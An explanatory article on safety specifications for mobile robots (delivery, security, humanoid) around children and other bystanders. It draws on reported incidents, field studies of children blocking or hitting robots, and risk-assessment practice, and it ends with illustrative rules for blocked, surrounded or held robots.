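# Safe behavior for mobile robots around children and other unpredictable bystanders

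## Bystanders, user models and what a behavioral specification is

A mobile robot is a machine that moves itself, using sensors to find its way and software to choose its path. For decades most robots worked in factories, behind fences or beside trained staff. Museums began running mobile robots among visitors in the late 1990s, and companies now run them in malls, airports and car parks and on sidewalks. The people there include toddlers, older people with walkers, wheelchair users, cyclists, and teenagers who stand in a robot's way to see what it does. Few of them chose to have a robot nearby. Keeping them safe requires a realistic description of who they are and a statement of what the robot must do when it meets them that is precise enough to test.

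### The machines

Sidewalk delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry food and parcels. Many US state laws call them personal delivery devices. Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* describes an early example that steers by cameras, GPS and ultrasonic sensors through neighborhoods its maker has already mapped. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that two Los Angeles companies, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, had about 100 robots in Chicago when it was published. Both companies received permits for central Washington in July 2026, according to DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026).

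Security robots such as Knightscope's K5 patrol and film. The K5 carries six lidars (laser range finders), thirteen sonar sensors and a loudspeaker. Boston Dynamics' specification sheet *Spot* (2020) describes a four-legged robot that can climb steps 30 cm high. Humanoids have become cheap enough for individuals to buy. Unitree lists its G1 from $13,500, and Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot by Unitree* gives the company's figure for its trotting speed. The Booster T1 is a little smaller, at about 118 cm and 30 kg. LIRA UNAM, a robotics laboratory in Mexico City, has exhibited this humanoid at a preparatory school.

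| Robot | Kind | Mass | Height | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship (2017 unit) | Sidewalk delivery | 25 kg | 57 cm without flag | 1.7 m/s | Science Museum Group |
| Spot | Four-legged | 32.5 kg | 84 cm | up to 1.6 m/s | Boston Dynamics |
| G1 | Humanoid | about 35 kg | 132 cm | over 2 m/s | Unitree; Dezeen |
| K5 | Security patrol | 190 kg | 164 cm | up to 1.3 m/s | Knightscope |

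Cleaning and guide robots vary too much in build for one typical entry. Robots for public floors weigh roughly 20 to 250 kg and mostly move at up to about 2 m/s, a brisk walk. Some can go much faster, such as Serve's third-generation delivery robot, which has a top speed of 11 mph (4.9 m/s) according to New Atlas. But Serve and Coco both told CBS News that their robots in Chicago cannot exceed 5 mph (2.2 m/s). The top speed a robot is built for may therefore be about twice the speed pedestrians encounter on a given street.

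A two-year-old is a little under 90 cm tall and weighs about 12 kg. The lightest machine in the table weighs twice as much, and the K5 about sixteen times as much.

### Operator, user, bystander

The operator controls or supervises the robot, sometimes remotely. In Chicago, for example, remote monitors can step in when a delivery robot gets into difficulty. The user is someone who has asked for what the robot does, such as the customer who ordered lunch or the café worker who loads it. A bystander is a person near the robot who neither operates it nor has agreed to interact with it. *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), the proposal for a workshop on human-robot interaction (HRI), calls such people "incidentally copresent persons" and argues that HRI, a field built on laboratory studies, had overlooked them. These roles can change. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), a field study of bystanders,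 points out that they sometimes end up helping a robot that needs assistance.

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, are wary of the word "bystander". People on a street are working, shopping or hurrying somewhere, and their presence is "incidental" only from the robot designer's point of view. Their caution is fair for studies of street life, but the word is still useful for safety because it identifies the people about whom a robot's maker may assume the least.

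Bystanders have not been trained to deal with the robot. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), a report on a three-day trial of a social robot in a church, notes that people in public spaces rarely get the chance to learn how to deal with the machine, and vary so much that designing for all of them is extremely difficult.

Bystanders have also had no instructions, because the manual goes to the buyer. Unitree asks users on its product page to keep a sufficient safe distance between the humanoid and people, but those people will probably never read the page. Spot's emergency stop works through the controller, which the operator holds.

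Bystanders can hardly refuse either, because a person who does not want to share the sidewalk with a robot can only leave the sidewalk. A city can sometimes refuse on residents' behalf. San Francisco, for example, restricted the number and location of delivery robots after complaints about congestion and accessibility. In Florida, however, state law prevents cities from banning the robots or capping their number, the Miami Herald reported.

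### The user model and where it fails

A user model is the designer's set of assumptions about who will be near the robot and how they will look, move and react. Every robot that moves among people has one, even if nobody wrote it down. It is built into the height of the cameras, the images used to train the person detector, and the way the robot chooses a path.

Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, define path planning in a way that makes the last of these visible. In slightly simplified notation, the robot looks for the path τ that minimizes

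c(τ) + λ · s(τ, τ̃)

Here c is the robot's own cost, such as travel time; s is a social cost, such as intruding on someone's personal space; λ is the weight on s; and τ̃ denotes the predicted paths of everyone else. The solution must also meet a hard constraint that the robot's body never overlaps with a person's *predicted* position. Because the formula doesn't include people's real positions, the planner can satisfy every constraint and still drive into somebody if the user model produces a wrong τ̃.

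Designers have changed what they put into τ̃. RHINO and MINERVA, robot museum guides in Bonn in 1997 and Washington in 1998, treated visitors as obstacles that do not react. This usually avoided collisions, but robots of this kind tend to block people's way. Later planners modeled the uncertainty in each person's movement separately, and in a crowd the uncertainty could grow until no free path seemed to exist and the robot froze. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe one practical fix, which was to have the robot predict that people will cooperate by adjusting their course too. This gets a robot through a crowd, but it makes the robot's plan depend on people stepping aside.

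Five assumptions fail often enough to deserve checking in any design.

The assumed person is upright and adult-sized, which leaves out crawling babies, wheelchair users, people who have fallen, and children crouching over dropped toys. Starship's cameras view only what is below knee height, to protect privacy. At that level an adult appears as a pair of shins and a crawling baby as a whole body, so software trained to recognize only one of these may miss the other.

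Bystanders may not see or hear the robot. They may be blind or deaf, or have their backs turned, and a machine 57 cm high is easy to overlook in a crowd.

The person walks steadily. Toddlers stop, turn round and run, and an older person may pause halfway across a path to rest.

Another assumption is that people will make way for the robot. This usually holds, so its failures are easy to miss. Pelikan and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of video around Starship delivery robots in two English towns and found people constantly "granting passage". Two pedestrians walking abreast fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost, and a window cleaner stopped work to clear a gap. A robot's record of smooth deliveries therefore depends partly on the agility of the people around it, and someone in a wheelchair cannot turn sideways to get past a lamppost.

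The person leaves the machine alone. The same recordings show a pedestrian grabbing a robot's antenna and young children blocking a robot's way while excitedly inspecting it.

Engineers tend to describe people who break these assumptions as unpredictable. Unpredictability in this sense is the gap between a person's behavior and the model, not a trait of the person. A parent would expect a toddler to dart back for a dropped toy, even when the robot's planner does not predict it. Pelikan and colleagues similarly say that scooters and building waste on the pavement seem to turn up at random, but there are always local reasons for them. Robots can also surprise people. In one clip, a robot brakes abruptly at some floor markings, with no obstruction visible to anyone on the street, and a pedestrian behind it almost trips.

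Machinery safety covers part of this gap with the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the maker did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behavior. "Misuse" is an awkward word for a three-year-old hugging a robot, since the child is not using it for anything. The concept is still useful because it depends on whether the maker could have predicted the behavior, not on whether the person behaved properly. A company that has watched children surround its robots can no longer treat it as a surprise when another group does the same. The maker must include foreseeable behavior in its analysis, though it does not have to make that behavior harmless in every case.

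### One rule, written three ways

A behavioral specification is a checkable statement of what the robot must or must not do under stated conditions. Checkable means that two people with the right instruments, watching the same test, would reach the same verdict. Serve and Coco told CBS News that their robots cannot go faster than 5 mph and that they slow down near pedestrians. An observer can check the speed limit with a radar gun, but almost any robot could be said to slow down near pedestrians, because that claim gives no distance or speed.

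The same rule can appear in three forms (the numbers are only for illustration):

1. Be careful near children.
2. The robot travels no faster than 0.5 m/s when a child is within 3 m.
3. On dry pavement, by day or under working street lights, the robot travels no faster than 0.5 m/s whenever a person, or an object that its software cannot identify, is within 3 m. The same limit applies when something blocks the sensors' view of any part of that zone. If a sensor fails, or if the surface or the light no longer meets these conditions, the robot halts within 1 m of travel and calls a remote operator.

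The first is an aim that may belong in a company's policy, but no test could show that a robot had failed to meet it. The second is measurable, but it protects a child only if the robot recognizes the child as a child. The third does not depend on that recognition, because it covers everyone and anything the software cannot identify. It also specifies the conditions a tester should reproduce and includes a fallback, which is the action the robot must take when those conditions no longer hold.

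A fallback needs as much thought as the rule it backs up. Halting, for example, can be dangerous when the robot is in a crosswalk or someone is walking close behind it.

Real rules mix the three forms. Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), a draft from July, would have required delivery robots to yield to pedestrians at all times, but it gave no way to measure yielding. It required brakes capable of an "immediate" stop, although a robot at 10 mph covers 4.5 m every second and no brake can reduce its stopping distance to zero. Other clauses were much more specific. They limited robots to 10 mph on sidewalks, 6 mph in areas that the county designated as busy and 5 mph in crosswalks, and they banned operation in school zones during the hours when the school speed limit applies. A robot that lost its signal to the operator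 had to stop automatically, and the stop feature had to keep it from coming to rest in a prohibited area at a prohibited time.

By November the proposed limits had risen to 8 mph on sidewalks and 10 mph in crosswalks, double the July figure, according to *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026), from the radio station Hits 97.3. Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reports that the plan then stalled because it would have cost more than the fees it brought in, which county code forbids. Crosswalk limits of 5 mph and 10 mph are equally testable because both are specific, but whether either is low enough depends on how badly a collision would injure someone and how fast the robot can stop.

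A written specification also helps engineers investigate an accident. If the robot broke its rule, they need to find the fault. If it followed the rule and someone still got hurt, either the rule or the user model behind it was wrong.

### Risk assessment and the order of remedies

Engineers normally derive such limits from a risk assessment, a procedure from industrial machinery set out in ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety. The designer first specifies the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, where it will run and who will be near it. The designer then lists the hazards, such as being struck, being pinned against a wall, having a foot run over or falling. For each hazard, the designer estimates the risk, decides whether it is acceptable and reduces it if not, then repeats the process because a remedy can introduce a new hazard.

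The risk estimate depends mainly on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether a person could avoid the harm once the danger arises. One common scheme, the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, assigns each factor one of two grades and uses them to set how reliable the protective function must be, from level a (lowest) to level e (highest).

For the function that stops a delivery robot before it touches someone, a designer who pictures alert adults might enter slight injury, frequent exposure and avoidance possible, and arrive at level b. Picturing a two-year-old could change the injury to serious and avoidance to scarcely possible, which gives level e for the same robot. Exposure counts as frequent in both cases, even though each pedestrian is near the robot for only a few seconds, because the scheme treats a stream of strangers like one person who stays.

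Remedies follow a fixed order. Safe design comes first, which includes reducing mass and speed, using a soft shell and eliminating gaps that trap fingers. Safeguards come second, such as a sensor that cuts power to the wheels when something enters a zone. Warnings, manuals and training come last, for whatever risk remains. The order reflects how much each remedy depends on the person at risk. A robot's low mass doesn't depend on anyone's behavior. A safeguard requires no action from the person, provided it works and can detect them, while a warning works only if somebody perceives it, understands it and acts on it in time.

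A two-year-old cannot read a label, has no reason to connect a beep with danger, and may well walk toward a flashing, talking box at eye level. In practice, a warning helps only if the adult looking after the child is close by and paying attention. Miami-Dade's draft required an audible alert that could reach pedestrians within 15 feet. At the draft's sidewalk speed limit of 10 mph, a robot covers that distance in about one second, which leaves a parent very little time to look up, find the child and get there.

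## Recorded injuries and near misses

Mobile robots have hurt people in malls, on a campus and at a street crossing. The evidence is mostly news reports, with some video and a few police and company documents, and in several cases the two sides disagree about what the robot did. Even so, in most cases a specific assumption about people or places appears to have failed.

### Children within reach

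In July 2016 a Knightscope K5 on patrol at Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) relays the account his mother, Tiffany Teng, gave to the television station ABC7. The robot hit her son's head, he fell face down, and the robot kept going and ran over his right foot. The foot swelled but did not break.

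Knightscope's incident report described a different sequence, in which the boy ran toward the robot, the robot veered left to avoid him, and he then ran backwards into its front corner. The robot stopped and the boy fell. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, told Fortune that the company was thankful there were no serious injuries.

The company added that the robot's sensors had registered no vibration alert and its motors no fault. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 2016 K5 weighed about 300 pounds (136 kg), roughly thirteen times as much as a child of that age. If the two collided at a relative speed of 1 m/s and then moved together, the robot's speed would change by only about 7 cm/s. An alarm designed to detect walls and curbs could easily miss a change that small.

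The two accounts imply different faults. If the mother is right, the robot either failed to detect a child lying in front of it or detected him and drove on. If the company is right, the robot detected the boy and steered to avoid him, but its path was safe only if he kept running in the same direction. That would still be a design fault, because toddlers often turn suddenly.

Teng also said that a security guard had told her the same robot hurt another child a few days earlier. Farber reports no confirmation of this. If it is true, the robot's operators already had reason to expect a second collision.

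Ten years later, a humanoid kicked a boy during a show at an amusement park in China. *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (Johnson, 2026) describes a video of the incident. Children and adults stand around the robot while it performs to music. It throws a few punches, spins and swings a leg. Its foot hits a child, who clutches his chest and doubles over. The robot then takes a few steps back and stands still. Chinese state media reported that the park paused the performance and that the boy had no serious injury. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 in a clown wig and the location as Xinjiang.

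Neither article establishes whether the G1 was playing back a stored routine or following an operator's commands. According to the subheading of Prada's article, engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended", but the article is mostly a joke and quotes no engineer.

Whether the G1 was running a stored routine or under an operator's control matters more for assigning blame than for preventing injuries. A stored routine runs the same way whether or not a child is standing there, unless a separate function monitors the space around the robot. An operator could intervene, but a spinning kick is over in about a second, which leaves hardly any time to notice a child and press a button. In both cases, the boy's safety depended on the audience keeping its distance. Some commenters on the video blamed him for standing too close, or his parents for letting him. The G1's leg reaches less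 than a meter, so a barrier two meters away would have protected him as long as the robot stayed in place.

### After the first contact

In September 2023, a Starship delivery robot knocked down an Arizona State University employee on campus. According to the police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, the robot hit her after "abruptly changing direction". It began to drive away, then reversed toward her while she was still on the ground. Starship reportedly offered her promo codes and its insurance information, according to the AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies Delivery Robot Reportedly Injures Arizona State University Employee*, an entry in a public catalog of reported AI failures.

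The second movement is more troubling. A person lying on the pavement no longer has the upright outline that a designer may have planned for. If the robot's software treats a collision as a blocked path, the robot may back up and try again, as it would at any blocked path. That would fit the reported movement, but it is only a guess at the cause.

The K5 dispute is partly about whether the robot stopped, as the company reported, or drove on, as the mother remembers. But stopping is not always the right response. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a November 2025 case in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. The car stayed there until emergency services lifted its right side, and the teenager went to the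 hospital with moderate injuries. Waymo said the teenager had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to get out before the car had fully stopped.

Machine safety engineers distinguish brief contact, from which a person can recoil, from contact that traps part of the body. If a robot's wheel is on someone's foot, the robot should release the foot, but if someone has fallen next to the robot, it should keep still. To respond correctly, the robot has to detect where the person is after the collision. Many robots don't, because a lidar on top and a few proximity sensors near the floor leave large blind areas close to the robot. Navigation research has concentrated on avoiding contact, so designers have much less to draw on when deciding what a robot should do after a collision.

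### Robots in the wrong place

In the case with the most injuries, the robot did not touch anyone who was hurt. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that a delivery robot entered a crosswalk in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light at about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport, the municipal bus company, put the number of injured at up to nine. Starship developed the robot, which belonged to the delivery platform Bolt. A camera on the bus recorded the collision, which pushed the robot across the road, according to *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026).

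The bus company says the robot left before the police arrived, and that leaving may be an offense. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, summarizes Starship's reply that telemetry showed the robot going to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. Both statements could be true if the police took longer than that to arrive. Getting off the road was sensible, because a robot left in a traffic lane could cause a second crash. Resuming the delivery before anyone had examined the robot is harder to defend.

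Starship attributed the error to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. It also announced software changes, according to *Starship Technologies*, the AI Incident Database's page on the company's recorded incidents.

*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, as saying that "exceptional situations do occur". The exact combination of conditions at that junction may have been unusual, but the individual conditions were common. Tallinn is dark by 6 p.m. from late October through the winter, and most cities have lit advertisements beside crossings.

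The design assumed that the robot could tell which light applied to it. Whatever check it made for approaching traffic did not stop it either, although the bus driver and other road users had noticed it coming. Earlier, in April 2020, a Starship robot had struck the wheel of a turning bus in Tallinn, without hurting anyone.

The injured passengers were inside a bus and may never have seen the robot. The robot could have followed every rule about its distance from pedestrians and still caused their injuries. A specification for a delivery robot therefore has to cover how other road users react to it, as well as what it might hit.

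A robot that stops in a bad place can be dangerous too. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) records that a Coco robot carrying an Uber Eats order got stuck on railroad tracks because of a hardware failure, and a passenger train destroyed it. In 2022 a freight train ran over a Starship robot stranded at a crossing in Oregon. The Miami crash injured nobody, but it shows the limits of having a robot halt and call for help, since a remote operator can do little beyond warning the railroad once the robot has broken down on the tracks. Keeping robots off such crossings is more reliable.

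A robot can trap someone by waiting, even when it is working correctly. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a Starship robot had blocked the curb ramp she needed to get off a busy street as the traffic light changed. The university suspended the trial. Waiting at the edge of the road until it is safe to cross is a reasonable rule for a robot, and most pedestrians could step onto the curb beside it, but for a wheelchair user the ramp may be the only way out of the traffic. There was no collision, but the designers' assumption that people can walk around a stationary robot was wrong in this case.

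### Two bus shelters in Chicago

On March 23, 2026, a Serve robot was almost halfway past a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighborhood when it veered and smashed through a glass panel. Popular Science describes videos in which the robot stands still for a few moments, backs up several feet and later drives away, shedding broken glass onto the sidewalk. A day later, a Coco robot broke through a shelter in Old Town. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) lists no injuries from either crash, but both were near misses because people wait for buses behind that glass.

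Coco called the crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. It began an internal investigation and took responsibility for the repair cost. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced a new positioning system trained partly on images from Pokémon Go players, and some people online suspected a connection. Coco replied that it was still integrating the system and that the root cause was unrelated to geolocation. Serve sent a crew to clear up the glass from its crash and said it was reviewing the incident. Neither company had explained its crash when Popular Science published its article.

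Two makers' robots failed in much the same way within 48 hours, so the glass itself is an obvious possible cause. Cameras and lidars often miss a clean panel and detect whatever is behind it instead. That could explain why a robot failed to stop, but not why a robot that was already passing the shelter turned toward it.

Coco also pointed to its speed limit of about 5 mph, but that limit evidently does not keep a robot from breaking through a glass panel. It also does not control the robot's direction.

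### A comparison from the road

The outcome of a collision can depend heavily on how fast the machine was moving before the person appeared. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who stepped into the street from behind an SUV during morning drop-off at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The child walked to the sidewalk, and the company called 911 and later reported minor injuries to the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

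Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The claim depends largely on reaction time. If the car and the human driver brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², the driver in Waymo's model begins braking only about 0.3 seconds after the car does, which is a believable difference between a person and a computer.

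But the comparison gives the human driver the car's own approach speed. Steady braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. The speed *v* from which the Waymo could have stopped completely, in the distance it had, is therefore

v² = 17² − 6², so v ≈ 15.9 mph

By this simple estimate, a car arriving about 1 mph slower would have stopped just short of the child. A careful driver passing parked SUVs outside a school at drop-off time might well have been going slower than that, though many drivers would have been going faster. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. Waymo's figure may be right for the situation it describes, but it doesn't show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed there.

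By the end of January 2026, NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, were both conducting inquiries. California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol had met with Waymo and reviewed the collision.

A sidewalk robot is much slower than a taxi, but it often has less warning, because a doorway, hedge or parked stroller can hide a toddler until the robot is a meter or two away.

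### Why nobody can compute an injury rate

An injury rate requires a count of injuries and a measure of exposure, and neither exists for robots in pedestrian spaces. NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles on public roads since 2021, but the order covers motor vehicles, not security robots in malls or delivery robots on sidewalks. Cities can make reporting a condition of their permits, and Chicago has also created a category for complaints about delivery robots on 311, its line for residents. Complaints help identify bad locations, but they mix injuries with annoyances, and their number depends on how many people know about the line.

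Most of what the public knows therefore comes from journalists. The Machine Record states that its Tallinn entry is based on press reports and has no linked document from a regulator or court. The AI Incident Database lists five Starship incidents between 2020 and 2026, two of them with injuries, but omits the Tallinn bus collision of April 2020. It also dates the Arizona State case to September 19, 2024, the day 404 Media published the police report, although the employee fell a year earlier.

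The number of people injured is also hard to count. Wilkins mentions a 73-year-old woman in Arizona who is suing Starship because one of its robots allegedly pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. Her case closely resembles the Arizona State case, but the article does not connect them, so they may involve the same woman or two different women.

Cases also reach the press for reasons that have little to do with how badly someone was hurt. The Xinjiang kick was on video, and the robot wore a clown wig. The Arizona State case became known because a reporter obtained the police report. There is rarely a video or police report when someone bruises a shin, a toddler sits down hard and cries, or a wheelchair user has to turn back.

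The best evidence is often the robot's own recording, which the company holds. In 2020, a Starship robot ran into the bumper of a car waiting at a light in Frisco, Texas, and the company reportedly refused to release the footage.

The exposure figures that companies publish measure business activity, such as deliveries and fleet size. Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* reports that Starship has made more than nine million deliveries and has 2,700 robots. Dividing those deliveries by the two injury incidents in the database gives one incident per 4.5 million deliveries. If the press reports only one injury incident in a hundred, the rate is one per 45,000. Nobody outside the company can tell which rate is more accurate.

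The number of deliveries is a poor measure of bystanders' exposure to robots. A robot crossing a university campus at night may pass no small children, while a trip of the same length past an elementary school in mid-afternoon could bring it close to dozens. Mileage has the same weakness. Delivery counts also don't apply to security robots that patrol malls.

Farber wrote in 2016 that Starship's robots had covered over 5,000 miles in tests and encountered more than 400,000 people, with no reported accidents. By a standard statistical rule, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For Starship, that upper limit is about one accident per 133,000 encounters, or one every 1,700 miles at the 80 people per mile implied by the test figures. A fleet with that accident rate would have about 600 accidents in a million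 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but 5,000 miles of testing is too little to show that.

A more useful denominator for children would be the number of times a child came within, say, two meters of a moving robot, broken down by the child's age and the robot's speed. Robots that track people to avoid them already collect part of this information, and their makers could publish totals without releasing images. The count would still be incomplete because a robot cannot log an encounter with a child it never detected.

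## How children and other bystanders behave around robots

Incident reports cover only the few encounters that went badly enough to be recorded. Researchers have also spent many hours watching robots in malls, underpasses and streets, where most encounters end without harm. Designers can base a user model on the researchers' notes and videos instead of guessing. Some of the most detailed work concerns children in a Japanese shopping mall.

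### Blocking, hitting and insults

For *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro, Suehiro and Kanda sent a Robovie 2, a wheeled robot with a head and two arms, through a shopping complex in Osaka. If someone stood in its way, the robot politely asked the person to move, and if the person didn't, it went in the opposite direction. Unsupervised children, particularly in groups, often blocked it on purpose, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. Some went on to hit, kick and shake it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

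Researchers call this whole range of behavior "robot abuse", but it puts the children at risk as well as the robot. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that a robot can fall over and hurt someone if people push it hard.

The Osaka team then programmed the robot to leave before trouble started:

1. The software checks whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 m, as a rough way of telling adults from children.
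2. It estimates the probability of abuse from their heights, the length of the interaction so far and the density of pedestrians. The team built this model from cases it had observed, which mostly involved groups of children with no adult close by.
3. A simulation of pedestrian movement lets the robot make the estimate in advance.
4. If the risk is high, the robot heads for a busier area or a taller person, so that an adult is there to step in.

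In the mall, children abused the robot less often when it used this method. However, Nishiwaki and colleagues note that the robot had to interrupt its work each time.

In *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2015), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues interviewed 23 of the children who had mistreated the robot. Of these, 74% described it as human-like and 13% as machine-like. Half believed their actions were "stressful or painful" for the robot. The reasons they gave most often were curiosity, enjoyment and pressure from other children.

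These answers suggest that pleading won't protect a robot, since many of the children thought they were hurting it and carried on. But an adult had just asked them about their bad behavior, and some may have said what they thought the adult wanted to hear. The interviews also left out children who had walked past without touching the robot, so the results can't show whether believing that a robot has feelings makes a child more or less likely to hit it.

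The influence of other children is clearer. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, traced how nine children escalated to serious violence against a robot and divided the process into four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They then tested the model on 12 hours of recordings with 522 children, and on 40 hours that included 363 children who had physically abused the robot. Children were more likely to approach the robot if others were already there, and more likely to hit it if another child was hitting it. Encouragement and joint action were associated with the most serious violence.

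These are correlations, and they may arise because rowdy children arrive together, but a designer can still use them. A robot that reacts only when someone hits it has missed the two earlier stages, when it may have only one child to deal with. It should start responding when the first person stops in front of it and stays there.

### Anger and withdrawal

Nishiwaki and colleagues tried making the robot act angry at that early stage. In a laboratory in Kyoto, 23 children aged 7 to 9 each spent four six-minute sessions with a patrolling Robovie. An adult helper showed the child how to block the robot, then sat in a corner and interacted with the child again only to encourage another try if the child had lost interest. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a new machine. It made only calm requests in one session, and its manner became furious, quietly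 angry or scolding in the others.

The software kept an anger score from 0 to 100, which rose by 2 points for every second that someone blocked the robot and fell by 0.5 for every second that nobody did. Mild anger began at 65, after about 33 seconds of continuous blocking, and strong anger at 95, after about 48 seconds. This works with one child in a room, but in a mall the robot could shout at a second child who stepped in front of it for what the first one did, because the score would take over three minutes to fall from 95 to zero.

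Only the furious version significantly reduced how often children blocked the robot. They blocked it 2.9 times per session on average, compared with 4.7 times when it stayed calm, but the total time they spent blocking it did not fall significantly. A few children kept blocking it for a long time whatever it did. Thirteen of the 23 later said they had been curious about its behavior or amused by it.

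The furious display could also be physically dangerous. The robot turned left and right on the spot and swung its right arm from side to side, as if to shake the person off, while a child was standing in front of it. A light arm moving slowly might do no harm, but a stronger humanoid making the same gesture could knock a child down. One possible rule is that a robot makes no gestures and does not turn on the spot while anyone is within reach of its arms or body. It could still raise its voice, although Nishiwaki and colleagues doubt whether robots should frighten children at all.

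When children hit Shelly, a robot tortoise, it pulls its head and limbs into its shell and stops interacting for a while. Its makers told IEEE Spectrum in *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* that other robots could use the same principle, because the interruption, not the shell, deters children. In their tests, a suitable hiding time reduced abuse without putting children off playing. A large robot without a shell can turn off its animated face, stop talking and keep still. This is a much safer deterrent than showing anger, which would make the robot move more.

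### Curious families in Pittsburgh

Most children who stop a robot do not hit it. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed 25 hours of a 2021 trial of Kiwibot delivery robots in three Pittsburgh neighborhoods, over 16 visits, and interviewed eight passersby. The robots weighed 15 kg, moved at up to 6.4 km/h (1.8 m/s) and carried a flag 1.2 m tall.

In one encounter, a robot stopped less than a meter from a mother and four children. All five gathered round it, and the smallest child asked why it had stopped. The mother told a child not to touch it and tried to move the family on, but they took about another minute to leave. Meanwhile, the group was blocking the sidewalk. Most designers would want the robot to stop, but stopping also made it easier to inspect. It kept showing a pair of eyes on its screen, which may have held the children's attention.

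On another day, two boys pushed and pulled a stationary robot until it had moved about 60 cm. They then ran to a second robot and pressed their hands against it. Their father watched from a little over a meter away, and a Kiwibot employee ended the game.

Adults handle robots too. One woman lifted a robot out of the gap where its wheel had stuck. Another freed one with her foot, after which its screen showed a thank-you message and it drove on. Helpers, children who hug a robot and teenagers who tip one over all have their hands or feet near the wheels, so a rule for being held should apply to all of them, without the robot needing to work out why someone is holding it.

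### Whether a robot should run away

The Osaka escape method looks weaker after these scenes. A five-year-old can outrun a robot limited to 5 mph, so the method depends on finding an adult who will step in. But the father in Pittsburgh was right there while his sons pushed the robot around.

Moving to a busier place may also backfire. Outside an elementary school at the end of the day, the densest crowd is likely to be children, and Yamada and colleagues found that more children approached when other children were present.

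Using a height of 1.4 m to distinguish children from adults misclassifies many eleven-year-olds, who are taller than that, and most wheelchair users, who sit below it. A robot using this rule might move away from a woman in a wheelchair because it classifies her as a child who could kick it, and approach a frail man of eighty for protection.

The most serious risk is the robot's movement. In the Kyoto experiment, children often walked close behind the robot or beside it. The robot did not react, because its software counted only people in front as obstructions. A robot like that can hit one child while backing away from another. A retreat might also start a chase, which seems likely enough with young children, although those in Kyoto were following a patrolling robot, not a retreating one. The Osaka trial measured how often children abused the robot, so a fall in that number does not mean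 the children were safer.

Weinberg and colleagues add that evasive moves may fail on a narrow sidewalk, where there is little room, other people may be too far away to help, and a sudden swerve can get in someone else's way. Turning away early, slowly and with a clear path ahead still seems reasonable. Once people are close on several sides, a wheeled robot should stay put. A specification could read as follows, with numbers that are only for illustration:

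1. **Blocked.** If someone stands within 1 m of the robot's front for two seconds, the robot stops and holds its wheels still. It may ask once to pass.
2. **Surrounded.** If people are within 1 m on two or more sides, or the sensors cannot see one side, the robot does not move in any direction. This includes reversing and turning on the spot. It switches off its animated face and alerts a remote operator within ten seconds.
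3. **Held, pushed or lifted.** The robot cuts power to its wheels and does not restore it until all contact has ended and the area within 1 m has been clear for three seconds.
4. **Leaving.** The robot announces that it is about to move and travels no faster than 0.3 m/s until it is 3 m away from everyone.

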